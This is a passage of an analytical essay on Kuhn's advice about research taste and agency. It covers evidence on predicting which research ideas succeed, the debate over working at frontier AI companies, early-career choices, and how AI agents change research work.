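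Asking several mentors helps only if they make different mistakes. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experts to predict which version of a web page had won a real test. Their agreement with each other was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the actual results was about zero. A common formula for the number of independent opinions in a panel is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 members and a correlation of 0.53, this gives about 1.8, the same as Dooskin's estimate. (Dooskin's company has a commercial interest in automated predictions of this kind.)

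It therefore makes sense to choose mentors who think differently from one another. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that trainees in biomedical research tended to be more successful when their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors had published dissimilar work. Records of nearly 40,000 scientists also show that protégés did best when they studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Neither finding proves causation, because stronger students may be more willing to leave a mentor's subject.

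### Whether people can learn to predict better

Two studies suggest that even experts start out poor at judging which ideas will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a research idea that reviewers had already rated, and then had reviewers rate the finished projects, which took 103 hours on average. The overall ratings before and after correlated at only 0.158 for the 19 ideas from human experts and at −0.092 for the 24 from an AI system.

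This is the closest test of Olah's first exercise, and the results aren't encouraging. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work; afterwards, they noticed weak experiments and high costs. But the sample is small, so the true correlation for the human ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. All the ideas were for prompting language models, and the reviewers did not discuss their ratings with a student, as a mentor would.

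In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested prediction more directly by showing experts pairs of ideas from AI papers and asking which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs that the researchers describe as challenging, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin flip, although individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but the researchers identified those experts from their answers to the same pairs, so some may just have been lucky.

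A language model learned to do better after training on 6,000 earlier pairs. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%, and it scored 64.4% on the pairs given to the experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that much smaller models can learn the task too. Past results therefore contain patterns that help predict which ideas will work. People may need far fewer examples than the model did, but a researcher who learned from four such comparisons a year would need 1,500 years to see 6,000, which illustrates the shortage of feedback that Olah and Nanda describe.

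*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train models to judge an idea's likely impact, and the skill carried over to later papers and to fields they had not trained on. This gives some support to the view that taste transfers, at least in machines. But citations record what other researchers chose to build on. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well AI systems anticipate a research community's choices, explicitly distinguishes agreement with those choices from the quality of the research.

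The evidence on training people is thinner. *Fostering students' creative thinking skills* (Ritter, Gu and colleagues, 2020) followed first-year students through a year-long, 140-hour creativity course. The students became better at producing ideas and at thinking of different kinds of ideas, but their ideas were no more original. Only 57 students on the course and 21 in the comparison group attended regularly enough to be included. In Kuhn's terms, the course seems to have widened the students' search.

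Training can improve people's predictions, at least in world politics. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that, in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. That improvement would lower the 0.228 in the earlier example to between 0.203 and 0.214. They also found that practice improved accuracy largely independently of cognitive ability, which supports Kuhn's belief in practising with feedback from reality. The forecasters had an advantage, however, because tournament questions have definite answers. Researchers can often find out whether an experiment went as they predicted, but they rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen a different problem.

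## Applying the advice to careers in effective altruism and AI research

Kuhn's essay has admirers in both effective altruism and AI research, but there are few public records of anyone using it. LessWrong's staff selected it for wider attention. An AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, cited it on the Effective Altruism Forum while telling potential applicants what it was like to work for the grantmaker's manager. The grantmaker admired the manager's professional values, such as ownership, calibration and attention to scale, and tentatively suggested five readings as reference points for them. Kuhn wrote two of the five, and the grantmaker added "especially taste" beside this one.

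In April 2026 the blogger Sebastian De Deyne recommended Kuhn's essay, saying it expressed his own views on meaningful work better than he could have. He admitted that he often starts a project without a proper schedule because he is afraid a plan would show that he is going to fail.

Career advisers seem to get their material on taste from sources other than Kuhn's essay. For example, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, collected advice from 16 podcast guests in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, which includes a segment where Olah talks about developing taste as a researcher. No training programme appears to have adopted Kuhn's essay, and nobody seems to have reported whether following it led them to choose better work.

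### Leverage for an employer and good done in the world

Kuhn's advice helps someone choose work inside an organisation whose mission they already accept. It doesn't help them decide which problem to work on or whom to work for. A simple formula, which is not Kuhn's, separates the two decisions:

good done per hour = L × v

An hour of work does L × v units of good, where L is leverage (how far the hour advances the employer's aims) and v, which can be negative, is the good the world gets from each unit of that progress. Suppose someone would have a leverage of 20 at a software company where v is 0.5, and a leverage of 4 at a charity where v is 3. An hour would do 10 units of good at the company and 12 at the charity, even though the person would have five times the leverage at the company.

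Kuhn faced the second decision when he left Wave. He explained at the time that other people there could by then take over every part of his job, so his leaving would hurt Wave much less than it once would have. He had also become worried about AI, because language models were reaching human level at new tasks faster than anyone expected and the best safety measures were easy to bypass. He credits Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as one of the main people who convinced him that the risks mattered.

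He then looked at organisations working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and narrowed them down to those where his experience of leading engineers would be most useful. He considered Anthropic "the clear standout" and thought very highly of its team.

He was much less sure about v. He wrote that he did not strongly endorse everything Anthropic did, and that much of his excitement came from "the vetting of other people I trust". He disclosed this to avoid contributing to an information cascade, in which people copy one another's choices and each copy looks like new evidence. He also thought Anthropic was probably speeding up the race to build transformative AI, at least somewhat. Most of the people he consulted thought the company's existence was worth the acceleration, but some were quite uncertain.

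It was reasonable for Kuhn to rely on other people while he was new to the field, and he intended to form his own view later. But advisers from one community may make the same mistakes. If the views of ten advisers correlate at 0.5, they amount to fewer than two independent opinions under the formula for panels of judges. The circle was also small. Kuhn credits Karnofsky with persuading him about AI risk, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Kuhn does not say that Karnofsky vetted Anthropic, but someone making the same choice today has reason to ask how independent their advisers are.

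### The dispute over working at AI companies

Some critics think v is negative at every leading AI company, even for people who work on safety. They argue that safety research can make a model more useful and so easier to sell. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control but also helped turn them into products. The critics add that respected safety staff make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules.

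One of these critics complained to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its board. Some had little to do with safety, and the critic thought many applicants would not know the companies' history. The organisation removed one listing but otherwise disagreed. It replied that technical safety research at these companies is not harmful on balance, and that even a role outside safety can be the best next step for some people.

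In July 2024, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that the company's listings should go because it had been manipulative and reckless. The writer would have removed Anthropic's jobs too, but thought the case "somewhat less clear". 80,000 Hours replied that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models, so people working on information security there, for example, would still be doing good work.

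80,000 Hours' general advice, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is more cautious than these replies might suggest. The organisation recommends some roles in safety, security and governance, but says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of powerful AI, and advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. In the formula, this means v depends on the role as well as the employer. This distinction between roles is harder to apply to someone who takes Kuhn's advice, because a person with a lot of initiative will not stay inside a job description. One commenter on a related post thought that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have too much agency to work on products without furthering the company's central mission.

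Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can solve alignment at a company that is racing to build the technology. One LessWrong commenter argued that if it can be done there, the good that safety staff do will far outweigh the harm from any speed-up. A critic who had been advising software engineers on the question credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but thought that no major company would notice its efforts were failing and stop. Someone who shares that view has little reason to join, however good the research is.

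Some people who share the critics' worries have still joined Anthropic, and others have left. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character, which is one of Kuhn's examples of a high-leverage research direction. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He moved to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

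The dispute became more bitter before Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that prominent people in AI safety had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on its first day of trading. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Anthropic replied that it has tried to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that competitors will compete on safety too. In the same month, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies.

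80,000 Hours last revised its guidance substantially in August 2024, so its comparison of the companies is out of date. Kuhn's reasons for joining Anthropic are even older, from when the company was small and its model was in private beta. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee can sometimes act as part of a company's conscience, particularly if the company is small, so that argument for joining Anthropic is weaker than it was.

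High leverage makes all this more important, because L multiplies harm as well as good. Suppose an engineer sees a 60% chance that each unit of a company's progress does one unit of good and a 40% chance that it does one unit of harm. If the engineer joins without investigating, the expected good per hour is 0.2 times L. If the engineer could learn the truth first, and join only if the company's progress does good, it would be 0.6 times L. Learning the truth therefore adds 0.4 times L per hour, which over a working year of 2,000 hours is 800 units for someone with a leverage of 1 and 8,000 for someone with a leverage of 10. Nobody can learn the truth for certain, and the example assumes that the engineer would do no good elsewhere, but a person with ten times the leverage still has ten times as much reason to investigate.

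High leverage also weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the job anyway. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer suggests the candidate will do the work better than the runner-up. If the candidate has a leverage of 10 and the runner-up has 6, the company gains 4 by hiring the candidate. The gap between them is probably large when the candidate is one of the rare people who can make success inevitable. If the company does harm, the gap is the extra harm the candidate adds.

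80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues' opinions and a high salary can make it hard to leave. Kuhn's habit of explicit prediction would help. Before their first day, when they don't yet have shares or friends at the company, a new employee could write down what it would have to do to make them resign.

### First jobs and good managers

cb, the grantmaker who cited Kuhn, gives different advice to people looking for their first or second job. In *cb's quick takes*, cb suggests that they consider choosing a job for a great manager rather than for direct impact. cb thinks young people in effective altruism tend to underrate what they could learn, because most have never had a manager and have tried only a narrow range of tasks. cb also claims to be "too young and stupid" to give career advice. Applicants can ask who would manage them and how often they would meet, then ask current employees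 what working there is like.

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. In the first, they would do 10 units of good in the first year and improve by 10% a year. In the second, they would do only 6 units in the first year, but a great manager would help them improve by 40% a year for three years, and by 10% a year after that. They would do more good per year in the second job by the fourth year, and more in total by the end of the sixth. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years should therefore give more weight to direct impact, and someone with a long career ahead should usually choose the job with the great manager.

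Kuhn would probably agree with much of this. A manager he admires taught him to ask what he thinks will happen, and managers decide how soon a newcomer gets the freedom to place bets. Working for a good manager is therefore one of the better ways to acquire agency and taste, and Kuhn's advice is more useful to people who have done so. The manager's employer still matters. 80,000 Hours agrees that skills and connections can count for more than direct impact early in a career, but it warns that people absorb the attitudes of those they work with, and a new graduate will absorb a great manager's attitudes more than most people would.

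### When AI agents do much of the work

Kuhn wrote the essay in April 2025. Since then, AI agents have taken over much of the work of writing code, so some of his examples would look different now. Agents don't get bored, so the patience that let one engineer categorise every kernel message matters less. Rewriting a codebase also takes much less work, so a team that disagrees about a rewrite can often just try it.

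Deciding which ideas to test is becoming more important. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. It says the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Good judgement about which ideas to test is more valuable when there are many more ideas than tests. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year. If it has 20 to choose from, a researcher whose estimates of their quality correlate with the truth at 0.5 will pick ideas about 0.40 standard deviations better than average, and one whose estimates correlate at 0.1 will pick ideas about 0.08 standard deviations better. If AI agents supply 200 ideas, the figures rise to about 1.03 and 0.21, and the gap between the two researchers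 grows from 0.32 to 0.83. This assumes that the agents' ideas are as varied and as good as the original 20. People's judgement would not become more valuable if the agents were also better at choosing.

The research group Epoch AI tested six current AI models on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In Kuhn's terms, these are mostly failures of taste.

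The gap is closing quickly, though. When a researcher at Epoch first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the two best models scored 65% on average. In November GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month.

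There are also signs of better judgement outside Epoch. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics and did original academic research, which he calls interesting and useful, for the business professor Ethan Mollick. When 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models generated from the scientists' own papers, reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses than older models, whose ideas were often alike. But no type of model proposed null hypotheses (that an effect does not exist) unless prompted, whereas people do so more readily.

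Physicists have usually already decided that an open problem is worth solving, so solving it is better evidence of taste in approaches than of taste in problems. The models may be developing taste in the same order as Kuhn's colleagues did, starting with approaches. If so, someone planning a career should expect an advantage in choosing approaches to disappear sooner than an advantage in choosing problems, and shouldn't count on keeping either.

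The writer Venkatesh Rao rejects the idea that people should aim to be highly agentic. After a few months of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he concluded that "being agentic is for machines" and that people should act like principals. He takes the terms from economics, where an agent has the information and ability to do things for a principal, who decides what is wanted and which risks to take. De Deyne used the slogan "you can just do things" approvingly to sum up Kuhn's advice on permission. Rao thinks the slogan was really about breaking social rules once the penalties had become small, and that they were small only for some people.

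Rao is right about the penalties, but otherwise he and Kuhn disagree less than it seems. Rao's principal chooses what to pursue and applies personal taste to decisions that the facts leave open, and much of that is what Kuhn calls taste and initiative. Rao also grants that people need some agency to stay in touch with the material world. Of the things Kuhn includes in agency, machines can most easily take over persistence on a well-defined task. But making success inevitable also includes persuading another team to lend someone and deciding what to cut, and colleagues will still want to know who is responsible if the project fails.

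The harder problem is how newcomers will acquire taste if agents do the practice for them. In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues that people develop taste by trying things, failing, and finding out what they like. She thinks they need to spend a lot of time without generative AI, and that using it makes them stop noticing its faults. Her argument fits Kuhn's view that people improve mainly through practice, but she bases it on observation rather than a test of how people learn.

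Agents could also speed up learning by running experiments overnight, which can ease the shortage of feedback that Olah describes. But researchers learn from the results only if they predict them first and read the data afterwards, and both steps are easy to skip when an agent can summarise everything. A newcomer might therefore build the first few systems by hand, then let agents run the experiments while still writing down predictions and reading the raw results.
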